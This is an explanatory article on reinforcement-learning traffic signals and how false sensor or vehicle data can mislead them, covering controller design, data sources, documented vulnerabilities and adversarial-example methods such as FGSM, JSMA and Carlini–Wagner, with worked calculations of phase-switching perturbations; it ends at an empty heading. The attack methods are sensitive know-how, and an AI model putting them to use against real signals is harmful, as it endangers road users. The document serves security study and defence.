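# Reinforcement-learning traffic signals and false data: how they can be misled and how they can be defended

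## How does a reinforcement-learning traffic signal work, and what data does it trust?

A reinforcement-learning traffic signal is a traffic light whose timing is set by a rule that a computer has learned by trial and error, usually in a traffic simulator. Every few seconds, the rule takes in data about traffic around the intersection, such as the number of vehicles waiting in each lane, and chooses which directions get a green light next. In simulation, these signals often cause much less delay than conventional ones, but they depend heavily on the data they receive. Detectors fail, cameras miscount, and where vehicles report their own positions by radio, someone can report vehicles that do not exist. Researchers have therefore begun to study, almost entirely in simulation, how false data affects these signals and how to limit the damage.

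### Intersections, phases and kinds of control

Each road that leads into an intersection is an approach, and a path from one road to another is a movement. A phase is a set of movements that can safely have a green light at the same time because they don't cross each other, such as northbound and southbound traffic going straight ahead.

Between two phases the signal shows yellow, and often a short red in all directions, to let the intersection clear. A yellow that is too short leaves some drivers unable to stop safely, and one that is too long tempts drivers to treat it as extra green, according to *Yellow Change Intervals*, a leaflet from the US Federal Highway Administration. National Academies guidance gives about 3 to 6 seconds for the yellow and typically 2 seconds or less for the all-red. Very little traffic moves in this time, so every phase change uses up some of the intersection's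 capacity.

A fixed-time signal repeats a plan that engineers based on past traffic counts, often with different plans for different times of day. An actuated signal uses detectors and a few rules. It extends a green while vehicles keep arriving, ends it when they stop arriving, and may skip a phase that nobody is waiting for.

Max-pressure control also uses live data, but chooses phases by a formula. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. For each movement, the controller takes the upstream queue and subtracts the downstream queues, weighted by the share of vehicles that turn into each. If ten vehicles are waiting to enter a road where four are already queued, the weight is six. The controller multiplies each weight by the rate at which that movement can discharge, adds up the results for each phase,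 and gives green to the phase with the largest total. In 2013 Pravin Varaiya proved that this rule keeps average queues bounded under any demand within the network's capacity, provided that queues take up no road space and the turning shares are known. Neither assumption holds on real streets, but a field trial of a version that uses travel times instead of queues still found travel times 4% lower than under an optimised fixed-time plan.

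Learned control replaces the hand-written formula with a policy, in practice a neural network, that maps the traffic data to a signal phase. Training sets the network's weights.

### The signal as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) sets out the standard form for traffic signals. It has a set of states (the traffic at the intersection), a set of actions (the signalling decisions), a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, a numerical reward after each action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

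One example is the controller that Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) trained as the attack target in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*. It runs a simulated four-way intersection modelled on a real one in Cologne, with eight signal-controlled lanes. For each lane, the controller receives the number of queued vehicles, divided by 40, and the time the first vehicle in the queue has waited, divided by 200 seconds. These 16 numbers form the observation. The action is one of eight phases, which the signal holds for ten seconds. If the phase is new, the first three seconds are yellow and the other seven are green.

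The reward is the fall in congestion over the interval. If W is the sum of the first vehicles' waiting times and Q the total number of queued vehicles, then

reward = (W before − W after) / 200 + (Q before − Q after) / 40.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the four left-turn lanes have just emptied and vehicles are waiting only in the straight-ahead lanes. Three are in the lane from the north, where the first has waited 50 seconds. Three are in the lane from the south (40 seconds), two in the lane from the east (10 seconds) and one in the lane from the west (6 seconds). The controller then receives 0.075 and 0.25 for the northern lane, 0.075 and 0.20 for the southern, 0.05 and 0.05 for the eastern, 0.025 and 0.03 for the western, and eight zeros for the left-turn lanes. The network turns these numbers into a probability for each phase, and the controller chooses the most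 probable phase.

Suppose the controller picks north–south straight ahead. After three seconds of yellow, seven seconds of green let the six vehicles through, while the drivers to the east and west wait another ten seconds. If nobody else arrives, W falls from 106 to 36 and Q from 9 to 3, so the reward is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. If the controller had picked east–west straight ahead instead, three vehicles would have left and six would have kept waiting. W would have risen to 110, Q would have fallen to 6, and the reward would have been 0.055.

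The controller is trained to maximize the discounted return, rather than the immediate reward. This return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over all later decisions, where γ is 0.99 in this design. A reward a hundred decisions ahead, about 17 minutes, is still weighted at 37%. If C stands for W/200 + Q/40, each reward is the drop in C, and the discounted return equals the starting value of C minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later values of C. The controller cannot change the starting value, so the best policy is the one that keeps future queues and waits lowest.

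The 16 numbers omit the phase that is already green. Two moments with identical queues can require different decisions, because changing phase requires three seconds of yellow. Strictly speaking, the controller therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which it receives an observation rather than the full state. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge this and, as is common, feed the observation directly to the policy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) adds the elapsed time of each current green to the input.

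Other designs differ in what the policy controls. In Alsaqabi's (2026) *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, the phases follow a fixed order and the policy sets only the length of each green. In Stern and Kiani's (2026) *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (connected and automated vehicles), the policy chooses the next phase based on counts of arriving and departing vehicles. In *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026), the policy also changes the lane markings, and the reward is +1 when throughput rises and −1 when it falls.

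| Design | Observation | Action | Reward | Learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues | Queue and first vehicle's wait, per lane | One of eight phases every 10 s | Fall in waits and queues | Proximal policy optimisation |
| Kwesiga and colleagues | Vehicles per lane, elapsed green | Next pair of compatible movements | Minus the total normalised delay | Proximal policy optimisation |
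| Alsaqabi | Queue and total wait per lane, current phase, elapsed green | Green length, 15 to 60 s | Vehicles served, minus queues and waits | Proximal policy optimisation |
| Stern and Kiani | Arrivals and departures per lane group | Next phase | Fall in total waiting time | Deep Q-network |

A poorly chosen reward can make a reinforcement-learning signal perform worse than a fixed-time plan. When Alsaqabi removed the queue and waiting terms from the reward and kept only the number of vehicles served, average delay rose from 27.8 to 76.6 seconds per vehicle, compared with 49.1 seconds under a fixed-time plan.

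### How the policy learns

There are too many possible states to list the best action for each one. Eight lanes that can each hold between 0 and 40 vehicles allow about eight trillion combinations of queues, even without counting waiting times. Neural networks avoid the need for such a list because they can generalise from the states they were trained on to similar ones.

A deep Q-network estimates a Q-value for each phase, which is the discounted return from choosing that phase now and the best phases afterwards. The Q-value should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, and training reduces the difference between the two. If the network estimates a phase's Q-value at 3.0, the reward is 0.50, and the best Q-value in the next state is 2.8, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 0.50 + 0.99 × 2.8 = 3.27. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the estimate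 slightly.

Stern and Kiani use standard techniques to keep this process stable. A replay buffer stores up to 100,000 past decisions, and the program learns from random samples of them because consecutive moments of traffic are too similar to teach it much. A second, slowly changing copy of the network supplies the targets, so that they shift more slowly than the main network's estimates. Early in training, the controller picks a random phase 95% of the time to learn what each one does. This share gradually falls to 5%.

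Proximal policy optimisation adjusts the policy directly. It trains two networks, an actor that gives each phase a probability and a critic that estimates the expected return from the current state. After each decision, the program compares the reward plus the discounted value of the new state with the critic's prediction. The phase becomes more probable in that situation if the result beat the prediction, and less probable if it fell short. The method also limits how far one update can go, so that one lucky stretch of traffic cannot overturn the whole policy. Saleh and colleagues and Kwesiga and colleagues both set this limit at 0.2. At that setting, if a phase had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.36 does not further improve the training objective.

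Training takes far more traffic than anyone would let an untrained program manage on a real street. The controller for the Cologne intersection learned from 100,000 decisions, equivalent to more than eleven days of continuous traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated hours on several computers. Most researchers use SUMO, an open-source simulator that models each vehicle's speed, braking and lane changes. Chen and colleagues also describe CityFlow, which simplifies the traffic to run about 20 times faster.

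The designs by Saleh and colleagues and by Alsaqabi keep their weights fixed after training, and the policy no longer receives a reward. If bad data leads it to make a poor choice, only the next observation can correct it, and that observation may also be bad.

Neighbouring signals are harder to control together because traffic leaving one arrives at the next. A single program controlling four intersections with eight phases each would have 4,096 joint actions, so most researchers give each intersection its own agent, or learned controller. They describe the whole as a Markov game, a decision process with several players. The agents can learn together in one training program or separately, each treating the others as part of its surroundings. Stern and Kiani trained agents separately for four intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota. They also tried shared rewards, and found fewer stopped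 vehicles when each agent's reward covered only itself and its immediate neighbours than when it covered the whole network. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (2025), neighbouring agents along a road exchange information, while *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) uses one agent for a whole region. Sharing information improves coordination, but it also allows a false count at one intersection to enter the calculations at the next.

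### From the road to the observation

In a simulator the program reads each queue and waiting time exactly, but on a street, equipment has to measure them. Inductive loops are wires buried in the road surface that register the metal of a passing vehicle. They are fairly cheap and accurate and work in any weather, but they wear out. Cameras and radar sit above the road and can cover different lanes as needed. Chen and colleagues report that both lose accuracy in bad weather, and that cameras also do poorly at night and on fast roads.

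Connected vehicles provide richer data by broadcasting their position and speed by radio. A roadside unit can combine these vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) reports into a queue length and a waiting time for each lane. The observation in the Cologne design comes entirely from such reports. In ordinary use, the reports are incomplete as long as few vehicles broadcast, so a signal still needs conventional detectors to count the rest.

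Sensor readings usually have to be turned into estimates before the policy can use them. A loop registers a vehicle passing over one spot, but the policy needs the number standing in the lane. Surtrac, an adaptive signal system already in use that does not rely on reinforcement learning, estimates this number from the difference between the counts at a detector further back and one at the stop line. If either detector misses a vehicle, the estimate is wrong. Researchers tend to pass over this step in their papers. Alsaqabi presents the Kuwaiti controller as needing only the counts from sensors buried in the road, yet its observation includes halted vehicles and accumulated waiting time, which a passing count does not measure directly. A survey cited by Chen and colleagues found that 67% of papers on learned signals named no data source.

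The network receives numbers with no record of their source. An input of 0.05 means two queued vehicles, whether it came from a loop detector, a camera or a radio message reporting a vehicle that does not exist. Unless the designer adds a separate check, the policy treats every input as equally reliable.

### Why a false input does not by itself cause conflicting greens

Suppose the report for the eastern lane in the worked example gives 22 vehicles when there are really 2. The policy's input for that lane rises from 0.05 to 0.55. If this makes the policy choose the east–west phase, three real vehicles get through, six keep waiting, and the true improvement is 0.055 instead of a possible 0.50. The choice is bad but still legal, because the policy can only pick from a list of phases that engineers drew up in advance, and none of them gives green to crossing streams of traffic at the same time.

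Timing rules restrict the choice further. Kwesiga and colleagues' controller follows the ring-and-barrier scheme used in American field equipment, which determines which movements may run together and the order in which they must end. At each decision, the program works out which actions the minimum green and clearance times allow, and reduces the probability of all others to nearly zero. Alsaqabi's policy cannot set a green shorter than 15 seconds and cannot change the yellow.

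Signals in the United States have a conflict monitor, also called a malfunction management unit, which is separate from the control software and watches for unsafe combinations of lights. If it detects one, it overrides the controller and sets every light flashing, as MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City region's planning council, explains. TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*, the Texas transport department's handbook, requires flashing red on all sides. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, a page from the US reference design for intelligent transport systems, describes flashing yellow instead, and adds a check that the lights agree with what the signal broadcasts to connected vehicles. In every version, the monitor compares outputs and has no information about how many vehicles are really waiting, so a false queue that leads to a legal green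 will not trigger it.

Even with these protections, a wrong choice can do harm. Chen and colleagues mention work that limits long red lights because frustrated drivers behave unsafely. A fixed order of phases limits the wait automatically. In Alsaqabi's design, which has four phases, greens of at most 60 seconds and three-second yellows, no phase waits longer than 189 seconds. A controller that can choose any phase at any time has no such limit unless its designer adds one.

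### How well learned signals perform on accurate data

Kwesiga and colleagues made the most demanding of the recent comparisons. They tested their controller against actuated control, the usual standard in American practice, after optimising the actuated timings with Synchro, a commercial signal-timing program. Over ten simulated runs at a hypothetical four-way intersection, their controller reduced average delay by 11.1% to 31.7%, depending on the traffic movement. These figures are for a demand pattern that was included in the controller's training. The researchers also kept demand between half of capacity and slightly above full capacity, reasoning that the methods perform similarly outside that range.

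Alsaqabi reports larger gains from a simulation of a real Kuwaiti intersection with measured hourly volumes. The reinforcement-learning signal had a delay of 27.2 seconds per vehicle, compared with 41.5 for an "actuated" controller and 50.7 for a fixed-time plan. This actuated controller is weaker than a standard one because it sets each green in proportion to the queue at the start, whereas a standard one extends or ends the green as vehicles arrive or stop arriving. The 34% advantage over it is therefore hard to compare with the result of Kwesiga and colleagues.

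Learned controllers can outperform fixed plans by a very wide margin. At the Cologne intersection, the average wait was 5.3 seconds under the learned controller and 38.9 under fixed-time control. This sevenfold difference is probably due in part to a poor fixed plan, since Alsaqabi's learned controller cut delay by slightly less than half. Stern and Kiani compared their learned signals with a fixed plan calculated by Webster's method, a textbook formula for signal timing. Outside the rush hour, the learned signals left fewer vehicles standing. At peak times, demand was so high that queues kept growing under every controller, although the learned one still generally did better. In a simulation of Toronto's Sheppard Avenue, learned signals cut the total time vehicles spent in the network by up to 19% compared with the city's own plan, according to the US Department of Transportation's summary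 *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026).

There is much less evidence from real streets. In 2022 Chen and colleagues knew of no reinforcement-learning signal in operation anywhere. USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a live pilot at one busy intersection that reduced time spent in traffic by about 30%. However, it calls the controller "AI-based", so the controller could use a method other than reinforcement learning.

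## Who could feed the signal false data, and how exposed are real streets?

To mislead a learned signal, someone has to get false data into its observations. Security researchers have found detectors and traffic-light apps on real streets that let false data through, but none of the signals involved used reinforcement learning. Learned signals are still rare outside simulation, and many connected intersections send information to vehicles without using the vehicles' reports to time their green lights.

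### Points of entry

University of Michigan researchers identified four places where an attacker could interfere with a connected intersection, according to Roads & Bridges' *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework for the cybersecurity of a traffic control system* (2019).

| Point of entry | Normal job | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Signal controller | Sets the lights | Direct tampering |
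| Roadside unit | Exchanges radio messages with vehicles | Direct tampering |
| Vehicle detector | Registers passing or waiting vehicles | False data |
| On-board unit | Broadcasts a vehicle's position and speed | False data |

Direct tampering means changing the signal timing itself. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, describes a US study of a network of 100 traffic lights. The researchers showed at real intersections that an attacker could freeze the lights or change their timing. Such attacks work on any signal, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning, because they bypass the rule that chooses the phase.

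False data doesn't change that rule, so the controller works as designed but on wrong numbers. The Michigan team considered this usually more realistic than direct tampering, which they believed requires physical access to the roadside equipment. Most existing signals use private wired networks and detectors in the road, so remote attackers have mainly had to go through a traffic management centre behind a firewall. Radio messages from vehicles could give them another way in.

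A roadside unit can also supply false data if it turns vehicle messages into the queue counts that the policy receives. An attacker who controls the unit could send a false count without directly changing the signal timing. Saleh and colleagues include this possibility in their attacker model.

### The false part and its limits

All false data fits one general form:

reported observation = true observation + false part.

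In the Cologne design, each of these is a list of 16 numbers, and the false part of an accurate report is 16 zeros. The form covers accidents as well as attacks. For example, if a broken detector misses two waiting cars, the false part for that lane is −2 vehicles, or −0.05 after scaling.

Saleh and colleagues set four limits on the false data. The attacker can invent at most 4, 10 or 20 vehicles per lane, depending on the test. The attacker can only add vehicles, because a false message cannot erase the real ones. The added vehicles affect only the attacker's own approach, and they change only its queue lengths. A real attacker could probably inflate the reported waiting times too, which would make the attack stronger.

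In the worked example from the previous section, three vehicles are waiting in the northern straight-ahead lane and none in the northern left-turn lane. An attacker on that approach with a budget of ten invented vehicles per lane, or 20 in all, could raise the straight-ahead queue input from 0.075 to 0.325 and the left-turn queue input from 0 to 0.25. The other 14 inputs would stay correct.

Someone who controls a detector's output could remove vehicles from the count as well as add them. The Michigan team limited the number of detectors and on-board units that the attacker could compromise, so the attacker had to find where they would do the most damage. In the team's simulation of a real road with six intersections in the evening peak, false data about a single phase at one intersection raised delay across the whole network by about 200%, because the queue spread back through neighbouring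 intersections. The team studied existing control systems rather than learned ones.

To measure the harm, Saleh and colleagues calculate all waiting times from the true traffic, never from the reports.

### Kinds of attacker

An attacker who has the policy's weights can calculate which change to the input would most affect the decision. Without the weights, an attacker may still be able to observe traffic on every approach, or perhaps only on one. Because the lights are public, even an attacker who sees only one approach can record its queues and the phases that follow, then use these records to train a surrogate model of the policy.

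Attackers also differ in whether they control one sender, many cooperating vehicles, or the sensor network itself. Saleh and colleagues compare eight published attacks, including their own. Seven work without access to the model's weights, but six require several nodes, meaning vehicles or other points in the network. Five use messages that a sender could physically transmit, while the other three alter data inside the system, such as the reward. Only Saleh and colleagues' attack needs no information about traffic beyond the attacker's own approach to the intersection.

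Simulating an attack with unrestricted access is still useful because it gives an idea of the worst case, but it is a poor guide to what a driver with an altered on-board unit could do.

An attacker may want to delay everyone or to shorten their own wait. Saleh and colleagues model both aims with the same surrogate and budget. To delay everyone, the attacker looks for the false report most likely to make the controller choose a different phase than it would on honest data. To shorten their own wait, the attacker looks for the one most likely to give their own approach a green. The Michigan team adds a third aim, causing unsafe situations. False data alone is less suited to this because no phase available to the controller gives conflicting movements a green at the same time.

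### Why a signed message can still be false

Connected vehicles sign their messages so that receivers can reject those from outsiders. The on-board unit holds a secret key and a certificate, a digital document in which a trusted authority vouches for the matching public key. For each message, the unit calculates a signature from the contents and the secret key. The receiver checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the certificate is valid. If anyone changes the reported position in transit, the signature check fails.

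A valid signature therefore shows that the message came from the holder of a recognised credential and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the vehicle is really at the reported position. A car will sign a wrong position if its satellite receiver is faulty or its owner has tampered with the unit. Saleh and colleagues point out that an attacker with stolen credentials can also send false reports that pass the check.

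To protect privacy, vehicles switch between short-lived certificates that do not identify the owner. Otherwise, anyone with a radio receiver could follow a car that used the same certificate for years. This also means that an ordinary receiver, by design, cannot tell when two certificates belong to the same car. If one sender manages to use several valid certificates at once, the signal may count several vehicles where there is only one, or none, and the nonexistent ones are called Sybil vehicles.

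The number of credentials an attacker needs depends on how the signal gets its counts. If a single device reports the total for an approach, an attacker can inflate it with one stolen credential. If the signal counts individual vehicles, the attacker needs a separate identity for each fake vehicle. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pass for twenty. They show what happens once a false count reaches the controller, but not how hard it is to get it there.

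Authorities can revoke a misbehaving sender's credentials, but only after someone notices the misbehaviour. The US Federal Highway Administration scheduled tests of misbehaviour detection for an industry event in June 2026, according to *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026), a newsletter from the US transport department's intelligent transport systems office (ITS JPO).

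### Cases from real streets

In the best-known case involving detectors, from 2014, Cesar Cerrudo, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found that wireless road sensors made by Sensys Networks sent their data unencrypted. An attacker could intercept the data and replay it to distort the traffic counts, according to ICS-CERT's *Sensys Networks Traffic Sensor Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2014), a US government advisory. The sensors also accepted modified software without checking it properly. An attacker could use this flaw to disable a sensor, and the signal might then fall back on preset timings.

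Cerrudo and the government's ICS-CERT disagreed about the danger. In IOActive's *Hacking Washington DC traffic control systems* (2014), Cerrudo cited the manufacturer's figure of about 200,000 sensors in use worldwide and wrote that anyone could hack them. ICS-CERT judged that an attack would take a high level of skill and that false counts would have only a limited effect on signal timing, and it knew of no public tool for exploiting the flaws. Sensys said its equipment already guarded against attempts to insert false data, according to Dark Reading's *Researcher Finds Potholes In Vehicle Traffic Control Systems*.

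Cerrudo's tests in Seattle, New York and Washington were passive, so they revealed a weakness but did not show a live signal responding to false counts. ICS-CERT's reassuring judgement is also limited to the signals of 2014, whereas a learned policy may use the same counts for every decision.

Sensys released updates that let the receiving equipment authenticate the sensor data. But a year later, Cerrudo tested sensors in San Francisco and found that their data was still unencrypted, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

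In 2020, Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn of the security company Zolder made real traffic lights in the Netherlands respond to cyclists who did not exist. They examined apps that tell a light when a cyclist is approaching, and found that they could turn a light green remotely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020). The lights did not check who was sending the data. Ten local councils had installed the system, and van Duijn thought the flaw might affect more than a hundred lights. In the abstract of their conference talk, held by the German library TIB, they say they succeeded on two platforms.

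Talking Traffic, the partnership of local authorities and app makers behind the system, replied that the flaw could not have produced green lights in conflicting directions. The partnership took the apps offline to improve them. Neelen said that fake cyclists from several directions could still disrupt traffic, though the pair had not tried this. Neelen was more worried about someone posing as an ambulance, but had found no sign that this was possible.

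None of these cases involved a learned controller. The attack on I-SIG didn't either. I-SIG is a rule-based program, and researchers explained in Scientific American that it would hold a green for a late arrival that didn't exist. The cases from real streets show that false data can get into traffic equipment and, in the Dutch case, change a light, but the evidence that it can mislead a reinforcement-learning policy comes from simulation.

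### Where learned signals already run

Traffic-R1, a signal system trained by reinforcement learning, manages real signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day, according to Zou, Yang and colleagues in *Traffic-R1* (2025). It is a language model with three billion parameters that learned to control signals in a simulator, with guidance from experts. Most researchers have attacked much smaller networks, so their results may not carry over to it.

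The KIVI project in Ingolstadt, Germany, set out to bring learned control to a network of more than 100 actuated intersections, starting with one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control Optimization*, Meess, Gerner and colleagues (2022) name three obstacles that had kept such controllers in simulation: too little live traffic data, incompatibility with existing signal equipment, and a lack of guarantees that the system would cope with unusual situations.

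Their plan keeps the existing controller. The policy sets only the earliest and latest time at which each phase may end, within limits fixed by engineers, and the ordinary actuated logic decides the exact moment. This would limit the effect of false data, since the policy could not extend a green beyond the engineers' maximum. But the policy would rely on a model that reconstructs the traffic from detector counts, so a wrong count could affect the estimate for a wider area.

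Other projects are labeled "AI" but use different or unspecified methods. According to USDOT, the signal in San Anselmo, California, tracks road users with its own sensors, runs up to ten traffic simulations a second, and selects the best of the permitted timing plans. Searching through simulated outcomes in this way does not require a trained policy. Mirjalili reports that the City of Moreton Bay in Queensland planned a trial of AI-controlled lights at one intersection for later in 2026, but does not name the method.

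Researchers still see wide use of learned signals as something for the future. Kwesiga and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that several challenges remained before the signals would be ready for real streets. Raphael Stern, who led the simulations in Hennepin County, thinks deployment is "just a matter of time", according to *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article from CCAT, a US transport research centre. Stern also expects someone to attack these signals as soon as there is an opportunity.

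### Where signals use vehicle data

Nobody has published a firm count of the intersections that use vehicle reports to set their lights. ITS JPO released a prototype map of US deployments in 2026, but was still collecting and checking the data. The map covers vehicle-to-everything (V2X) technology, which includes warnings to drivers and pedestrians as well as messages to signals.

The best national figures come from the *Intelligent Transportation Systems Deployment Tracking Survey* (Aaron, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), carried out between October 2023 and January 2024. Of the 276 state transport districts that replied, 21% were developing, testing or deploying connected-vehicle technology, and another 24% were planning to. Among districts that operate signals, 82% used inductive loops, 78% used video and 77% used radar or microwave detectors. Adaptive signal control was present in 36% of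 these districts, but that category includes systems that do not learn. In all these figures, a district that had equipped a single intersection counted the same as one that had equipped hundreds.

For most American signals, then, loops, cameras and radar are a more likely source of bad data than vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages. Attacks in the research that rely on V2I messages would not work on a signal that uses only loops.

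A region can have many roadside units but few signals that depend on vehicle reports. Georgia had connected-vehicle technology at more than 1,200 signalised intersections, with another 700 sites ready for a newer version, according to METRO Magazine's undated article *Georgia DOT Celebrates Connected Vehicle Technology Integration*. But the state's transport department, GDOT, configured the roadside units in its deployment project to send vehicles the current signal phase and a map of the intersection. Vehicle messages influenced the lights only in two pilots, one for fire engines in Gwinnett County and one for buses on a route in Atlanta.

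In Texas, similarly, a pilot in College Station used roadside units at five intersections and on-board units in 49 university buses to warn pedestrians and cyclists about turning buses (Texas DOT, 2026). A larger federal programme is paying $60 million for V2X sites in Texas, Utah and Arizona. *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (ITS JPO, 2026) reports that the Texas and Utah sites demonstrated their systems in July and August 2026. Both showed signals giving priority to emergency vehicles, and Utah also showed priority for buses. In an earlier check in Texas, the roadside units were at real intersections, but the only vehicles with on-board units were several test vehicles (ITS JPO, 2026).

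In these priority systems, a vehicle only requests a green light, whereas the learned controller in the Cologne simulation estimates traffic entirely from vehicle reports. A false request could still do harm, but the system can prevent this by checking that the sender really is an ambulance or a bus. That check would not help a controller that has to accept reports from every private car.

The Netherlands is closer to the situation in the simulations. Its "smart" traffic lights combine data from road sensors, connected vehicles and phone apps, according to the government's Algorithm Register. The province of Zeeland has used such lights since April 2023. App data helps them detect approaching traffic earlier and decide how long to stay green (Algorithm Register, *Intelligent Traffic Control Installation (iVRI) at traffic lights*, 2025). The register lists the system as high-risk AI, but this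 does not mean that the lights use reinforcement learning. In 2020, DutchNews.nl reported plans to connect some 1,200 Dutch crossroads to the internet.

None of these programmes uses the kind of system that Saleh and colleagues attacked, a reinforcement-learning policy that relies entirely on vehicle reports. Exposure could grow quickly if reinforcement-learning signals are combined with V2X. The US national plan of 2024 aimed to have V2X on 20% of the national highway system by 2028, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*.

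In December 2025, cybersecurity researchers at Georgia Tech began working with Georgia's transport department to protect its cameras, sensors, message boards and other connected devices, according to *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026). They are mapping the network, including equipment that belongs to cities and counties, and collecting examples of its normal data so that machine learning can detect irregularities. They also use a simulated copy of the network to study the small industrial computers that open and close the gates of reversible lanes. The project covers much of the equipment that could supply data to a future learned signal, but so far it has not addressed how a signal should respond to a false count.

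## What can an attacker do who can alter the controller's inputs or its training?

Early research on attacks against reinforcement-learning traffic signals mostly did not address how false data would get in. Researchers assumed that an attacker could change the inputs just before they reached the neural network, or interfere with the network's training, and measured how much worse traffic became. Later researchers have questioned these assumptions but still use many of the same methods.

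### Why a small change can switch the phase

A policy network scores each phase, and the controller chooses the phase with the highest score. The scores change gradually as the inputs change, but the choice switches abruptly. If the top two phases have nearly equal scores, a small change in the observation can make the controller choose the other one.

Suppose a controller chooses between a north–south green and an east–west green. It receives the queue and the first vehicle's wait on each approach, scaled as in the Cologne design. It scores each phase by adding 10 times the scaled queues and 5 times the scaled waits on the two approaches that phase serves (both weights are invented for illustration).

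| Approach | Queue | Queue / 40 | First vehicle's wait | Wait / 200 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 0.125 | 40 s | 0.20 |
| South | 4 | 0.100 | 30 s | 0.15 |
| East | 4 | 0.100 | 36 s | 0.18 |
| West | 4 | 0.100 | 30 s | 0.15 |

North–south scores 10 × 0.225 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.00, and east–west scores 10 × 0.200 + 5 × 0.33 = 3.65, so north–south gets the green. If an attacker reports two extra vehicles in the east, the east–west score rises to 4.15 and the controller switches to east–west. One extra vehicle would have raised the score only to 3.90, which is still below 4.00.

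The attacker has to invent more vehicles when the lead is larger. With 15 vehicles in the north instead of 5, north–south would lead by 2.85 instead of 0.35, and the attacker would have to invent 12 vehicles in the east.

An attacker who can change all eight inputs can change each one by far less. Lowering the four north–south inputs by 0.007 and raising the four east–west inputs by 0.007 shifts the balance by 0.007 × (4 × 10 + 4 × 5) = 0.42. The lead of 0.35 becomes a deficit of 0.07, and the phase switches. In real units, this changes each queue by 0.28 of a vehicle and each wait by 1.4 seconds. These small changes add up because they all push the balance in the same direction, and the effect grows with the number of inputs.

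A real policy network is more complicated than this formula, but its scores usually respond to small changes in any one observation in roughly the same way. The gradient, which lists how fast an output changes with each input, replaces the weights 10 and 5.

### How to calculate the change

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest way to use the gradient. Let x be the observation, a the phase the controller would choose, θ the network's weights and J a loss that rises as the network becomes less likely to choose a. The attacker calculates

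η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, a)), and sends x + η.

An FGSM attack moves each input by exactly ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The change of 0.007 in the example is one such attack. If the controller turns the two scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, the probability of north–south falls from 0.59 to 0.48.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes fewer inputs by larger amounts. The attacker picks a target phase t and gives every input a saliency, which measures how well raising that input would promote t at the expense of the other phases. If f is the network's output for each phase, the saliency of input i is

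S(i) = (∂f_t/∂xᵢ) · |Σ_{a≠t} ∂f_a/∂xᵢ|,

or zero if raising the input would lower f_t or raise the other outputs in total. The attacker then changes the inputs with the highest saliency. In the example, with east–west as the target and f as the phase probabilities, the eastern and western queues each have a saliency of 5.9 and the two waits 1.5. The north–south inputs have zero. The attack therefore starts with the eastern or western queue, as the invented vehicles did.

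Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, published in 2017 for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that works. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(Z_b(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ), −κ),

where Z_t is the score of the target phase and Z_b the highest score among the others. The first term keeps the change small. The second pushes the target phase upwards until it leads by the margin κ, after which only the size of the change counts. The constant c sets the balance between the two. In the example, the smallest change that produces a tie moves each queue by 0.28 of a vehicle and each wait by 0.7 seconds. FGSM moves the waits twice as far because it ignores the fact that they have only half the weight.

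Two more recent methods treat the network as a policy instead of a classifier. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, define both for traffic signals. In each, the attacker may choose any false observation s′ from B(s, k), the set of observations in which no input differs from the true value s by more than k. To maximise the difference in action, known as MAD, the attacker chooses

s′ = argmax D(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s′)),

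where π gives the phase probabilities and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A large difference does not always mean a different phase. With k = 0.007 and the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the false observation that switches the phase in the example reaches 0.022. The opposite change, which only makes the controller more certain of north–south, reaches 0.021.

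To minimise the estimated value, known as MinQ, the attacker chooses

s′ = argmin Q(s′, π(·|s′)).

As written, the formula also gives a low value when the false observation describes heavy congestion, even if the chosen phase is still the right one. Q(s, π(·|s′)) would be a better measure of harm because it evaluates the chosen phase against the vehicles actually waiting.

FGSM, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack need the network's gradients, so an attacker without the weights has to compute gradients on a surrogate model. For MAD and MinQ, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the controller and see its actions or value estimates. Anyone at the roadside can see the controller's actions by watching the signal phase, but not its value estimates (Q-values).

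### Attacks published from 2021 to 2024

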